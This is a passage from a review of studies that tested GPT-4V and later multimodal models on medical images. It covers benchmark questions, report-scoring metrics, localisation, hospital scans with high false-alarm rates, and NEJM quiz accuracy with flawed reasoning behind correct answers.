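The GPT-5 figure is uncertain. Florea and colleagues give 70.9% for GPT-5 and 74.9% for the smaller GPT-5 Mini, but *Benchmarking GPT-5 for Zero-Shot Multimodal Medical Reasoning in Radiology and Radiation Oncology* (2025) reverses the two scores. Chen and colleagues had to rerun their tests after finding that an earlier evaluation had recorded empty responses from models whose usage quota had run out.

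GPT-5.5 came close to the 81.2% that a specialist model had reached by 2023. But VQA-RAD has been public since 2018, so newer models may have seen its questions during training. Florea and colleagues raise this concern about any model trained on public data.

Scores on PathVQA's closed questions have about doubled since GPT-4V, but some of the gain comes from changes in the test. Yan and colleagues found that GPT-4V got 35.3% right, while Florea and colleagues later reported 69.0% for GPT-4o and 70.9% for GPT-5. Yan and colleagues had selected their questions by hand. Florea and colleagues removed ambiguous questions and required a definite choice, so hedged replies were no longer possible. Nobody ran GPT-4V under the later rules, so it is unknown how much of the gain these changes explain.

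Models still do poorly on open-ended questions about disease. *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025) tested models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a large set of questions about CT and MRI scans. Most scored below 20% when they had to name the pathology in free text, and the best, Google's medical model MedGemma, reached 30.6%.

### How software scores a written report

For report generation, Liu and colleagues used MIMIC-CXR, which contains 377,110 chest X-ray images and 227,835 reports from one Boston hospital. Its official test set has 3,858 samples. Checking thousands of generated reports by hand for every new model is impractical, so researchers use software to compare each one with the radiologist's original.

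The oldest measures, such as BLEU from machine translation research, count shared words. BLEU-1 is the share of words in the generated text that also occur in the reference, and BLEU-4 also counts runs of up to four words. Both penalise text that is too short. If the radiologist wrote "There is a small left pleural effusion", the generated sentence "There is a small right pleural effusion" matches six words out of seven, although it puts the fluid on the wrong side. "Slight fluid around the left lung" is correct but matches one word out of six.

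CIDEr, a measure for image captions, also counts shared words and phrases but gives more weight to rare ones. A stock phrase such as "no acute fracture" adds little to the score because it occurs in many reports, while the rarer "splenic calcifications" adds more.

Clinical F1 compares the findings in the generated and reference reports, using a program that records which conditions each report mentions as present. Precision is the share of the conditions in the generated reports that the reference reports confirm, and recall is another name for sensitivity. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum. If 50 patients have a pleural effusion and the model reports one in 40 patients, 20 of them correctly, precision is 50%, recall is 40% and F1 is 0.44. Reporting a finding on the wrong side of the body doesn't affect the score.

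| Model | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | CIDEr | Clinical F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2Transformer, for general image captions | 0.332 | 0.101 | 0.142 | not given |
| METransformer, for radiology reports | 0.386 | 0.124 | 0.362 | 0.334 |
| R2GenGPT, for radiology reports | not given | not given | not given | 0.389 |
| GPT-4V | 0.338 | 0.061 | 0.033 | 0.330 |

GPT-4V used about as many of the right individual words as older captioning models did, but it had the lowest BLEU-4 and CIDEr of all twelve models in the comparison. This pattern would be expected from a model that can use radiology vocabulary but has not learned one hospital's reporting style, which the specialist models had learned from that hospital's own reports. Liu and colleagues explain the low CIDEr similarly and suggest that repetitive phrasing may also have contributed.

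The clinical F1 scores are much closer together, and Liu and colleagues called GPT-4V competitive on this measure. However, its F1 may not be comparable with those of METransformer and R2GenGPT. The F1 formula reproduces those two models' published scores exactly from their published precision and recall. For GPT-4V, a precision of 0.353 and recall of 0.365 would give 0.359, not the published 0.330, probably because the scores were averaged differently. If GPT-4V's score were computed like the others, it would be above METransformer's instead of just below it, so the order of those two models is unsettled.

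### The radiologist's ratings

Liu and colleagues also asked a trained radiologist to rate 100 of GPT-4V's reports as high, medium or low for agreement with the originals. They divided the automatic scores into the same three bands and used Kendall's tau to compare each measure's ranking of the reports with the radiologist's. Kendall's tau is the share of report pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

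| Judge | High | Medium | Low | Kendall's tau with the radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 10 | 35 | 55 | |
| BLEU | 1 | 2 | 97 | 0.03 |
| CIDEr | 5 | 53 | 42 | 0.05 |
| Clinical F1 | 3 | 29 | 68 | 0.24 |

Only clinical F1 was significantly related to the radiologist's ratings (p = 0.002). ROUGE and METEOR, which also measure shared wording, did no better than BLEU and CIDEr. F1 did better because it compares the conditions the two reports mention, and the radiologist was judging whether they described the same patient. Most words in a chest X-ray report describe normal structures or link the findings together, so two reports can share many words even if one misses the pneumonia.

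A tau of 0.24 is still weak. F1 doesn't distinguish a small effusion from a large one, and it leaves out any condition missing from the program's list. One radiologist's ratings of 100 reports are also limited evidence for choosing a measure.

Liu and colleagues argued from these results that GPT-4V's reports could be much better than the usual measures indicate, but the three bands don't support this. The team created the bands by rescaling each measure so that the worst report in the sample got 0 and the best got 100, and called everything below 40 low. BLEU put 97 reports in the low band because a few reports scored far above the rest, so that count doesn't show how good a typical report was. The CIDEr results contradict the argument, since CIDEr put 58 reports in the upper two bands and the radiologist put only 45 there.

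The paper's summary is more favourable still, stating that GPT-4V "excels in understanding medical images" and can write high-quality radiology reports. But the radiologist rated 55 of the 100 reports low and 10 high. Even if BLEU had underrated every report, that would not explain the radiologist's low ratings. The journal version, *A systematic evaluation of GPT-4V's multimodal capability for chest X-ray image analysis* (2024), has a narrower title that fits the evidence better, because the reports and boxes all came from chest X-rays.

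A highly rated report could still contain errors. In the example that Liu and colleagues printed, the original report described probable pneumonia in both lungs, an enlarged heart and several stents. GPT-4V got the main finding, reporting patchy areas in both lungs and suggesting infection. But it did not mention the stents or clearly identify the enlarged heart. It also said the centre of the chest had shifted to the right, perhaps because of a problem on the left. The original mentions no such shift, and a doctor might well order another scan to explain one.

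The original reports have gaps too. On another X-ray, GPT-4V described a plainly visible medical device that the radiologist's report had left out. Any measure that compares the two reports would count this correct observation against the model.

### Normal and abnormal example reports

Before the main test, Liu and colleagues tried four prompts. One contained no example reports. The other three each contained two, which were both normal, both abnormal, or one of each.

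The examples in the prompt influenced GPT-4V's reports. When shown a normal chest X-ray, it wrote a normal report if the examples were normal or mixed, but reported abnormalities that weren't there if the examples were abnormal. When shown an abnormal X-ray, it described the lungs as normal if both examples were normal. Liu and colleagues found that the mixed prompt consistently gave better reports, and used it for the MIMIC-CXR scores.

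The paper illustrates the effect with single X-rays and does not give a score for each of the four prompts, so the size of the effect is unknown. If it is common, it is a serious weakness, because a radiologist who has just read two normal X-rays still has to see the tumour on the third. The mixed prompt removes the bias towards one answer but does not make the model any better at seeing what is in the image. The effect also matters for how to interpret the 0.330, which is the score for the best of the four prompts. A hospital user who pasted in two recent reports as a guide to style might well choose two normal ones.

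### The same X-rays in a later test

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4V Cannot Generate Radiology Reports Yet*, reached the opposite conclusion from Liu and colleagues using X-rays from the same source. They tested the November 2023 version of GPT-4V on a random sample of 300 MIMIC-CXR studies with five different prompts. Its F1 score for conditions that were present ranged from 0.085 to 0.181, compared with 0.473 for the best published model.

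Much of the difference from 0.330 may come from how the scores were calculated. Jiang and colleagues calculated F1 separately for 14 categories and took the plain average, so a rare category such as fracture counts as much as a common one such as effusion. They also excluded cases where GPT-4V refused to write a report, whereas Yan and colleagues had marked every refusal wrong. The samples and prompts differed as well.

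Worked examples with images improved the style of the reports but not their content. BLEU-4, a measure of word overlap, rose from 0.035 to 0.053, while F1 for present conditions fell from 0.117 to 0.085.

Jiang and colleagues then tested whether GPT-4V's answers depended on the X-ray at all. They grouped the X-rays by the condition in the radiologist's report and counted how often GPT-4V named each of 13 conditions in each group. If its answers depended on the images, GPT-4V should have named fluid in the lungs more often for patients who had it. The conditions in the radiologists' reports differed greatly between the groups, but the conditions GPT-4V named did not differ by more than chance.

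Among the six most common conditions, 21 of 30 comparisons showed no detectable effect of the patient's true condition on GPT-4V's answers. Only its answers about support devices, such as tubes and wires, varied consistently. This agrees with the case studies, where GPT-4V detected implants but missed subtler findings. The 21 comparisons do not prove that the condition had no effect. One patient can belong to several condition groups, which makes the groups more alike, although the radiologists' labels still separated them clearly.

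To test report writing separately from image reading, the team gave GPT-4V the correct list of conditions for each patient and asked for a report. F1 rose to 0.885. A radiologist judged 43 of 50 such reports clinically usable, against 42 for LLaMA-2, an openly available language model the team had trained on radiology reports. GPT-4V's reports scored lower for clarity, at 3.7 out of 5 against 4.9. GPT-4V's main problem was therefore reading the X-ray, the task a doctor would most need it to do.

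Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) added GPT-4o in a revised version published under the same title. GPT-4o's F1 on the MIMIC-CXR sample ranged from 0.134 to 0.273. The revised version uses the name "GPT-4V" for GPT-4o in most of its text, so a reader who quotes it may attribute the newer model's scores to the older one.

Specialist models' scores on this measure have barely changed. *Pre-training, Reasoning, Benchmarking* (2026) lists three models from 2026 with a clinical F1 between 0.331 and 0.336 on MIMIC-CXR and reports 0.348 for its own model. GPT-4V's score in 2023 was level with these, but the match is probably a coincidence of different calculations. The list records how each team averaged its scores, and the method is unclear for some entries.

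A newer kind of measure avoids several of these problems. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to split both reports into single findings, match those that describe the same thing, and grade each difference by whether it would change the patient's care. If the doctor ordered the scan to rule out a blood clot in the lungs, leaving out "no pulmonary embolism" is a critical error, which a count of abnormal findings would miss. Radiologists who checked the software's decisions on 60 studies agreed with 98.5% of its matches and 93.6% of the errors it counted.

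Corbière and colleagues compared 23 report-writing models with a fixed template that describes a normal scan whatever the image shows. Several chest X-ray models made fewer significant errors than the template, but most CT models made more, because they reported more false findings than true ones. Liu and colleagues did not compare GPT-4V with such a template, so their scores cannot establish whether its reports were better than one.

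### Boxes on chest X-rays

Liu and colleagues tested localisation on MS-CXR, which contains 1,162 pairs of a chest X-ray and a short phrase, such as a description of an enlarged heart. Each pair comes with a box that radiologists drew or checked. The researchers gave GPT-4V the phrase and the image size in the prompt, and asked for the corners of the box.

GPT-4V's mean IoU was 8.3%, the score two boxes of equal size get when they share about 15% of their area. The seven specialist methods scored between 22.9% and 59.4%. Wu and colleagues had also found weak localisation, with a mean of 0.16 on their few hand-picked images. Format and wording can't explain this result as they could for the questions and reports, because IoU measures only how well a box overlaps the correct one. Liu and colleagues suggested that GPT-4V had learned mostly from ordinary photographs.

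Newer general models are better at localisation, but still poor. Chen and colleagues tested them on SLAKE, a radiology dataset with boxes around organs and abnormalities, using 418 requests such as "Locate the liver". GPT-5.5 did best with a mean IoU of 0.24, followed by Gemini 3 Flash with 0.20 and GPT-5.1 with 0.16. A fixed-size box in the centre of every image scored 0.10, and two models designed for medicine scored lower than that. Many errors were boxes around a whole organ when the target was a small lesion. GPT-4V's 8.3% on MS-CXR and GPT-5.5's 24% on SLAKE can't be used to measure progress between the two models because the datasets have different targets.

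Specialist methods score much higher here, though their scores also fall on harder data. *Enhancing Medical Visual Grounding via Knowledge-guided Spatial Prompts* (2026) reports a best mean IoU of 50.3% on a successor to MS-CXR. TransVG scored 58.9% on MS-CXR but below 45% on the successor. On two other chest X-ray datasets, *CheXGround* (2026) raised the score for locating abnormalities from 25.5% to 35.5%.

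*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) also used the MS-CXR boxes from 452 cases to test whether chest X-ray models rely on the image, and some of the models ignored it.

A model can answer questions accurately without being able to show where it found the answers. Chen and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on the answers from VQA-RAD and SLAKE. Its accuracy on SLAKE's closed questions rose from 64.6% to 77.1%, but it then produced no usable boxes in 418 attempts to mark locations. Adding a small share of box examples to the training raised its mean IoU to 0.39, from 0.11 before any of this training, and left its answers about as accurate.

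## Hospital images checked by radiologists and other physicians

The benchmark scores did not show how often GPT-4V raises false alarms or whether a radiologist would accept its answers on a hospital's own patients. Several teams tested this by running the model on scans from hospital archives. These archives are private, so their images were unlikely to be in GPT-4V's training data, while images from public datasets may have been. The archives also contain many normal scans, which the case studies mostly lacked. In these hospital studies, radiologists judged the meaning of each answer, so a correct diagnosis counted even if its wording was unexpected.

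### One week of scans at an Israeli hospital

Brin, Sorin and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing GPT-4 Multimodal Performance in Radiological Image Analysis*, chose 52 images from all the scans that Sheba Medical Center recorded in one week. A senior radiologist and a resident, a doctor still training in the specialty, picked clear-cut cases that a resident should be able to diagnose. Of the 52 images, 36 showed disease and 16 were normal. The team uploaded them to ChatGPT, asked the model to identify the condition and describe the key findings, and judged each answer by consensus.

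GPT-4V named the modality correctly for all 52 images. It named the body part correctly in every X-ray and CT image but in none of the 16 ultrasound images. It identified the disease in only 11 of the 36 abnormal images: 8 of 12 X-rays, 3 of 15 CT images and none of 9 ultrasound images. Difficult images can't explain the low score, because the team had left out doubtful cases.

Of GPT-4V's 52 answers, 38 contained at least one error. The team classified the errors and found that GPT-4V missed a disease in 14 images, misnamed one in 9, and invented one in 19. A misnamed disease usually does less harm than a missed one because it still alerts the doctor that something is wrong. Some images had more than one error, such as a scan in which GPT-4V overlooked a blocked bowel and described a bladder that wasn't there.

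GPT-4V reported nonexistent disease in 13 of 16 ultrasound images, 5 of 21 CT images and 1 of 15 X-rays.

### From 52 images to 230

Brin, Sorin and colleagues (2024) published a larger version under the same title in *European Radiology*, with 230 images from emergency patients in the first week of October 2023. The team again kept only clear-cut cases, although the abstract describes the images as consecutive. It excluded every case whose original report expressed doubt, as well as poor-quality X-rays of patients lying down. The results therefore apply to easy images, not to all emergency department images.

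This time the team sent the images through the API and asked GPT-4V for the modality, the body part and the disease, "or normal if none is shown". The first prompt had not offered "normal" as an answer. The table excludes images for which GPT-4V gave no answer.

| Image type | Body part correct | Diseased images correct | Normal images correct | Both together | Hallucinated disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
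| Chest X-ray | 52 of 52 | 17 of 29 | 17 of 22 | 66.7% | 19.6% |
| CT | 98 of 101 | 19 of 53 | 17 of 46 | 36.4% | 51.5% |
| Ultrasound | 39 of 64 | 5 of 29 | 1 of 37 | 9.1% | 60.6% |
| All | 87.1% | 41 of 111 | 35 of 105 | 35.2% | 46.8% |

The journal's main result of 35.2% is not directly comparable with the preprint's 30.5%, because the preprint counted only diseased images, while the journal version also counts correctly recognised normal ones. On diseased images alone, the journal figure is 36.9%. The preprint's 11 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate between about 18% and 47%, so the two results are consistent.

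The journal version also changed the definition of hallucination. It has no separate class for misnamed diseases, so a wrong diagnosis on an abnormal image counts as a hallucination. For example, GPT-4V reported a torn spleen with internal bleeding on an abdominal CT that showed gallstones. In the preprint, the rate was 36.5% for invented findings alone and would be at most 54% with misnamed diseases included. The journal's rate of 46.8% falls between these figures and does not show that the model got worse.

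Even so, 46.8% probably understates the share of answers that contain something invented. One chest X-ray showed cloudy areas in both lungs, more on the left. GPT-4V reported cloudiness on the right and a shift in the centre of the chest, which the image did not show. Brin and colleagues counted the answer as correct because it recognised the cloudy areas. They found errors of meaning or location in ten X-ray answers and two CT answers that named the disease correctly. Normal X-rays show no disease, so the ten must be among the 17 diseased X-rays in the table that GPT-4V identified correctly. That leaves seven of 29 where it both named the disease and described it accurately.

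The team also counted pacemakers and signs of earlier chest surgery as X-ray findings. GPT-4V had been good at spotting implants in the case studies, so including these findings may have raised its X-ray score.

The team excluded 14 images from the disease score because GPT-4V declined to answer or replied "unknown". Counting them as wrong would lower the overall score only from 35.2% to 33.0%.

### The ultrasound failures

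GPT-4V recognised one of 37 normal ultrasound images as normal. It identified testicles correctly in 1 of 15 images. In the preprint, it had mistaken normal testicles for a diseased kidney or liver six times. Misidentifying the organ makes the diagnosis almost certain to be wrong, because tissue that is healthy in a testicle would be abnormal in a liver.

When shown an image of a kidney swollen with urine, GPT-4V reported gallstones in the pelvis. A doctor would notice this error at once because the gallbladder lies under the liver. A false report of a tumour in the correct organ would be harder to catch.

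GPT-4V identified the body part correctly in 39 of 64 ultrasound images but the disease or its absence in only 6 of 66, so failing to recognise the organ doesn't explain all of the poor result. The person holding the probe knows where it is on the body, but a single frame often gives few clues. In *From Anatomy to Pathology*, Fettahoğlu, Ak and colleagues (2026) tested how much knowing the probe's position helps a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 92 ultrasound images. The model named the visible structures fully correctly in 47.8% of cases from the image alone, and in 82.6% when it was also given a short code for the probe's position. Fully correct answers about disease rose only from 35.9% to 48.9%.

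These images came from textbooks, so the model may have seen them during training. Even so, when given only the image, it reported disease in 19 of 34 normal images. The textbook study used a stricter scale than Brin and colleagues, so the difference between its 35.9% and GPT-4V's 9.1% is not an exact measure of improvement. Newer models are still weak at finding disease on ultrasound.

### False alarms and human readers in Regensburg

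In *Toward Foundation Models in Radiology?*, Strotzer, Nieberle and colleagues (2024) at the University of Regensburg in Germany had doctors read the same images as GPT-4V under the same conditions, which the Israeli team had not done. They used 515 X-ray, CT and MRI images from 470 patients, and 345 of the images were abnormal. The team ran GPT-4V through the API in February and March 2024. It wrote a free-text report on each image and answered yes-or-no questions about particular conditions. Four board-certified radiologists and a first-year trainee from another specialty also answered the yes-or-no questions.

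GPT-4V again recognised the modality every time, and the body part in 99.2% of images. Its reports identified 45 of 50 brain tumours on MRI but none of 33 collapsed lungs. They also described an abnormality in 147 of the 170 normal images, a false-positive rate of 86.5%. A model that reports disease this often will sometimes be right by chance, so the brain tumour result may overstate its ability to recognise tumours.

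On the yes-or-no questions, GPT-4V's sensitivity ranged from 56% for strokes caused by a blocked artery to 100% for brain haemorrhage. Its specificity ranged from 8% for brain haemorrhage to 52% for collapsed lung. Together, the human readers reached 97.2% on both measures.

The haemorrhage result shows why the two measures have to be reported together. GPT-4V found all 25 haemorrhages, but it also reported bleeding in 23 of the 25 scans without any. Of its 48 positive results, 25 were correct (52%). Because half the patients in the test had a haemorrhage, a positive result gave a doctor almost no new information.

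The many false alarms in Israel and Regensburg conflict with the case studies by Wu and colleagues, in which GPT-4V often reported abnormal scans as normal. Differences in prompt wording, or between the chat page and the API, may have contributed, but neither hospital team set out to test this. Because GPT-4V leaned towards disease in some studies and towards "normal" in others, nobody could have corrected for its bias by assuming a single direction.

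### What the error rates mean for 100 emergency patients

Suppose 100 emergency patients each have one scan, and 30 of them have a disease that the scan shows. The table shows the results of applying the journal version's error rates to these patients, rounded to whole patients.

| GPT-4V's answer | 30 patients with disease | 70 patients without |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 11 | 23 |
| Disease reported as normal | 5 | – |
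| Wrong or invented disease | 11 | 41 |
| Other error, such as the wrong body part | 3 | 6 |

GPT-4V would be right about 34 patients, fewer than half of the 70 that a program calling every scan normal would get right.

About 63 patients would get a report naming a disease, and it would be correct for 11 of them, roughly one in six. The "normal" reports would be more reliable but not safe, since 5 of the 28 patients who received one would be ill. If only 10 of the 100 patients had a disease, GPT-4V would wrongly report one for about 52 of the 90 healthy patients.

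When GPT-4V reports a disease that isn't there, the harm depends on the disease. Brin and colleagues show a normal head CT on which GPT-4V reported bleeding inside the skull. A CT may look normal in the first hours after a stroke caused by a clot, and a doctor who believed such a report might withhold a clot-dissolving drug that the patient needed.

GPT-4V's results depend heavily on the type of scan. It did best in this study on chest X-rays. If all 100 patients had one, it would correctly assess about 72, call 7 sick patients normal and report a disease in 16 healthy ones. At their error rates, the human readers in Regensburg would miss about one sick patient and raise about two false alarms. These figures are not strictly comparable with GPT-4V's, because the human readers saw different images and only had to answer yes or no.

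### Every finding on a chest X-ray

A correct main diagnosis is only part of a radiology report. In *Evaluating GPT-4V (GPT-4 with Vision) on Detection of Radiologic Findings*, Zhou, Ong and colleagues (2024) gave the October 2023 version of GPT-4V 90 chest X-rays and asked for a table of every positive finding, including which side it was on and its code in ICD-10, the international classification of diseases. Half the X-rays came from a National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection and half from the Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC).

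On average, GPT-4V reported 5.8% of the findings on an NIH X-ray and 16.8% on a MIDRC X-ray. When it also had to name the correct side of the body, the figures fell to 3.5% and 4.9%. It most often missed breathing tubes, catheters in large veins and worn bones. Doctors often order a chest X-ray to check that a tube is in the right place.

These scores also include errors that have little to do with reading the image. In the printed example, GPT-4V correctly noted that the patient had medical devices in the chest but gave the code for implants in the urinary or genital organs, so its answer counted as wrong.

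The reference standard also has a weakness. The text-only version of GPT-4 drafted each reference table from the radiologist's report, and a finding stayed in the table if at least two of three readers accepted it. For the NIH X-rays, one reader's agreement with the final table was no better than chance.

Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the share of findings detected to 10.4% on the NIH images and 37.1% on the MIDRC images. Zhou and colleagues warned that the model might have reused codes from the examples. That would raise the score for common findings even if the model read the X-rays no better.

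### Doctors rate the advice

Accuracy does not distinguish harmless errors from dangerous ones. In *GPT-4V(ision) Unsuitable for Clinical Care and Education*, Senkaiahliyan, Toma and colleagues (2023) asked doctors in Toronto to judge whether GPT-4V's answers were dangerous. Unlike the hospital teams, they took their images from public websites, mostly teaching collections. They asked GPT-4V to act as an expert tutor and explain each image to a medical student.

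Two senior surgical residents and an internal medicine specialist rated all the answers. A heart rhythm specialist also rated the answers on electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, and a dermatologist rated those on skin photographs. The general set covered 13 kinds of image, including CT, MRI, endoscopy and recordings of brain activity. It lists 63 images but 69 assessments, probably because the team used more than one prompt for some images.

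| Rating | General set (69) | ECGs (24) | Skin photographs (49) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image interpreted correctly | 15 | – | – |
| Correct advice | 16 | – | – |
| Dangerous advice | 30 | 9 | – |
| Average scores from 1 to 5 | Comfort with students learning from the answer: 1.8 | Overall interpretation: 2.25 | Plain description: 3; medical description: 2.5; list of possible diagnoses: 2 |

The raters found dangerous advice in 43% of the general answers. If all of it was also incorrect, more than half of the incorrect advice was dangerous. The heart rhythm specialist judged GPT-4V worse than the automatic reading from standard ECG software in all 24 ECG cases. Doctors already have that reading, so GPT-4V would have added only risk.

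The number of dangerous answers is less certain than the number of wrong ones. The team doesn't define "dangerous" or report how often the three general raters agreed or how it combined their votes. The raters saw the correct diagnosis beside each answer, which helped them detect errors but may also have made errors look more obvious and serious. The printed list of questions about ECGs has none about danger, although the results include nine dangerous answers. The tutoring prompt also differed from a request for treatment advice.

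Senkaiahliyan and colleagues concluded that GPT-4V should not replace a clinician's decisions. Only 15 of its 69 interpretations were correct, so the conclusion holds even if the raters were somewhat too strict about danger. The images may also have been in the training data, which should have helped the model. The study provides less evidence about GPT-4V as an aid, because the team did not compare doctors or students who used it with those who didn't.

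### What single images and small panels leave out

The Israeli and German teams chose single representative images. As with the key slices in the case studies, GPT-4V didn't have to search a whole scan, but it also couldn't see the neighbouring slices or, in ultrasound, the movement that some findings depend on. A program reading complete scans would process many more normal slices and could wrongly report disease on any of them.

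Brin and colleagues also gave GPT-4V no patient history, so their scores do not measure how well it would do with the history in the prompt. *Revolution or risk?* tested GPT-4V with patient history on other hospital images.

Two people selected the Israeli cases and marked the answers together, so it is unknown how far other radiologists would have agreed. Brin and colleagues acknowledge that their selection was subjective. They also report only one answer per image, although GPT-4V's answers could vary between attempts. The hospital data came from one centre in each country, and scanners and patients differ between hospitals.

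### Newer models on hospital images

Some better general models still have these problems. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* (von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues, 2026) tested seven systems, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0, between December 2024 and March 2025 on 180 X-ray, CT and MRI images from the university hospital in Aachen, Germany. Given only the image, the systems gave the correct diagnosis in 134 of 1,260 answers (10.6%), and 1,026 answers (81.4%) contained at least one invented finding.

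This hallucination rate is higher than the 46.8% found for GPT-4V in Israel partly because the Aachen team counted any invented finding, while Brin and colleagues counted only wrong diseases. The Aachen images also covered a broad range of severity, not just clear-cut cases. When the team asked GPT-4o which finding had led to its diagnosis, it named one that fit the diagnosis in 93.9% of cases, whether or not the image showed it. A reader who checks only that a report makes sense would therefore miss many invented findings.

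Four later studies each tested general-purpose models on one type of image. *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-5 in Detecting and Localizing Acute Ischemic Stroke* (Gökçen, Kuşdoğan and colleagues, 2026) used MRI slices from 220 emergency patients in Turkey. *Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT-5 for Detecting Pediatric Pneumothorax on Chest Radiographs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used 380 chest X-rays of children in Taiwan, half of them with a collapsed lung. *Clinical Performance Tradeoffs of ChatGPT-5.2 Thinking (OpenAI) Compared with Radiologist Interpretation* used mammograms of patients referred for biopsy. *Comparative evaluation of multimodal large language models for diagnostic accuracy* used children's ECGs.

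| Test | Model | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke on MRI | GPT-5 | 100% | 83.6% |
| Collapsed lung on children's X-rays | ChatGPT-5 | 57–61% | 96–98% |
| Breast cancer on mammograms | ChatGPT-5.2 | 95.1% | 10.3% |
| Significant abnormality on children's ECGs | ChatGPT | 47.9% | 76.7% |
| Significant abnormality on children's ECGs | Gemini 3 | 79.9% | 36.7% |

The stroke result is the best of these, and much better than the 56% sensitivity GPT-4V reached for stroke in Regensburg. The Turkish team used a good control group, drawn at random from patients who had also arrived with stroke symptoms. However, two emergency doctors who knew which patients had had a stroke chose four slices per case, and for the stroke patients they picked the slices where the abnormality was largest. Gökçen and colleagues state that the study did not test whether GPT-5 could find a stroke in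 a complete scan.

The equal split between stroke and control patients also makes GPT-5's alarms look more reliable than they would be in that hospital. Among the 990 eligible patients, 110 had a stroke. At the measured specificity, GPT-5 would also have flagged about 144 of the 880 patients without one, so only 43% of the patients it flagged would have had a stroke. That could still be useful for deciding whose scan a radiologist reads first, but it would be far too low for deciding on treatment.

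ChatGPT-5 made the opposite error on the children's X-rays. It rarely reported a collapsed lung in a healthy child, but missed about four in ten of the real cases. Under the American size criteria, it found only 18–22% of small collapses, compared with 75–79% of large ones. When it did detect a collapse, it identified the correct side more than 96% of the time. Wang and colleagues repeated one prompt after two days, and again after two months on ChatGPT-5.2, and performance did not change significantly. They had excluded X-rays with other lung diseases or visible tubes, which emergency doctors also have to read.

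On mammograms, ChatGPT-5.2 found 58 of 61 cancers, while radiologists found 50. However, the model also flagged 35 of the 39 patients without cancer, compared with 17 for the radiologists, so its higher detection rate is not strong evidence of skill. Its overall accuracy was 62%, and calling every patient positive would have scored 61%. Expert reviewers found that many of its false alarms marked harmless structures or artefacts at the edge of the image.

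## Quiz and examination scores, and the reasoning behind right answers

GPT-4V assessed only about a third of the Israeli hospital images correctly, yet it often scored above 80% on published medical quizzes and examinations, and in one comparison it scored slightly higher than doctors. The format accounts for much of the difference. A quiz question usually comes with a written history and a list of possible answers that includes the correct one. Question writers pick images that show the disease clearly. There is almost always a disease to find, so a model rarely loses marks for reporting disease in healthy people, as GPT-4V did in Regensburg.

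### 207 quizzes from the New England Journal of Medicine

The *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) publishes an online quiz, the Image Challenge, that shows a picture from a real case and offers five possible answers. In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4V on the 207 quizzes that appeared between January 2020 and February 2024. They entered the first 100 quizzes through the chat page in October 2023 and the rest in March 2024.

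The prompt required GPT-4V to describe the image, recall medical knowledge that the question did not state, and reason step by step from both to a choice, in three separate sections. Readers could then see whether an error began in the image description, the recalled knowledge or the reasoning.

A senior medical student answered every question and sorted the quizzes into nine specialties, which did not include radiology. The largest were dermatology and general internal medicine, with 34 quizzes each. The team recruited one physician per specialty, a resident or a fully qualified doctor, who answered that specialty's questions both from memory and with outside resources such as internet searches. The physicians then judged GPT-4V's three sections, using the journal's official answers and explanations.

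| Who answered | Correct out of 207 | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians with references | 197 | 95.2% | 91.3–97.7% |
| GPT-4V | 169 | 81.6% | 75.7–86.7% |
| Physicians from memory | 161 | 77.8% | 71.5–83.3% |
| Medical student from memory | 127 | 61.4% | 54.4–68.0% |

GPT-4V answered eight more questions correctly than the physicians working from memory, a difference that is not statistically significant. The quizzes were not easy, since BiomedCLIP, a smaller model trained on 15 million captioned figures from medical articles, scored 25.1%, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

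Physicians who could consult references did much better than GPT-4V, and doctors at work can look things up too. But the journal posts its quiz answers online, so some physicians in the study may have found them through a search engine, and their score of 95.2% may be too high.

Jin and colleagues found it promising that GPT-4V and the physicians made different mistakes. GPT-4V correctly answered 36 of the 46 questions that the physicians missed when answering from memory, and 7 of the 10 they missed when they could use references. On one quiz that every human got wrong, it recognised a tongue ulcer as a rare complication of giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries.

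A physician with references would benefit from GPT-4V's answers only by knowing when to trust them. GPT-4V got 38 questions wrong, and the physicians with references had answered 35 of those correctly. If they had switched to GPT-4V's answer whenever they disagreed with it, they would have gained 7 correct answers and lost 35. A physician working from memory who did the same would have gained 36 and lost 28.

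### Flaws behind the right answers

The judges found at least one flawed section in 60 of GPT-4V's 169 right answers (35.5%). The image description was flawed in 27.2% of the right answers, the reasoning in 12.4%, and the medical knowledge in 8.9%, with some answers flawed in more than one section. The judges found no flaws in the explanations for the other 109 right answers, which made up 53% of all the quizzes.

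That 53% can't be compared with the physicians' 77.8%, because nobody graded the physicians' reasoning. Doctors also sometimes choose right answers for poor reasons, which Jin and colleagues planned to examine in later work.

The flaws differed in seriousness. On one quiz GPT-4V correctly identified malignant syphilis, a severe form of the disease, but did not recognise that two skin lesions seen from different angles had the same cause. On another quiz, about pupils that narrow for near objects but not for light, it picked the right answer without properly ruling out a similar sign with a very different cause. The marking scheme graded explanations with minor gaps as "partially correct". If the 35.5% includes these explanations, some of the flaws would have made no difference to a patient.

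A second internal medicine physician also marked that specialty's 34 quizzes. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.70 for the reasoning, 0.56 for the medical knowledge and 0.47 for the image descriptions. The image descriptions had the most flaws and the weakest agreement, so a different panel could have found a noticeably different rate of flaws in them.

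Among the nine physicians, those who answered more questions correctly also found more flaws in GPT-4V's explanations (rank correlation 0.92). Those who scored lower may have overlooked errors, in which case the 35.5% rate of flawed explanations is too low. Nine physicians, each marking different questions, are too few to confirm this.

### One question with a wrong reading and a right answer

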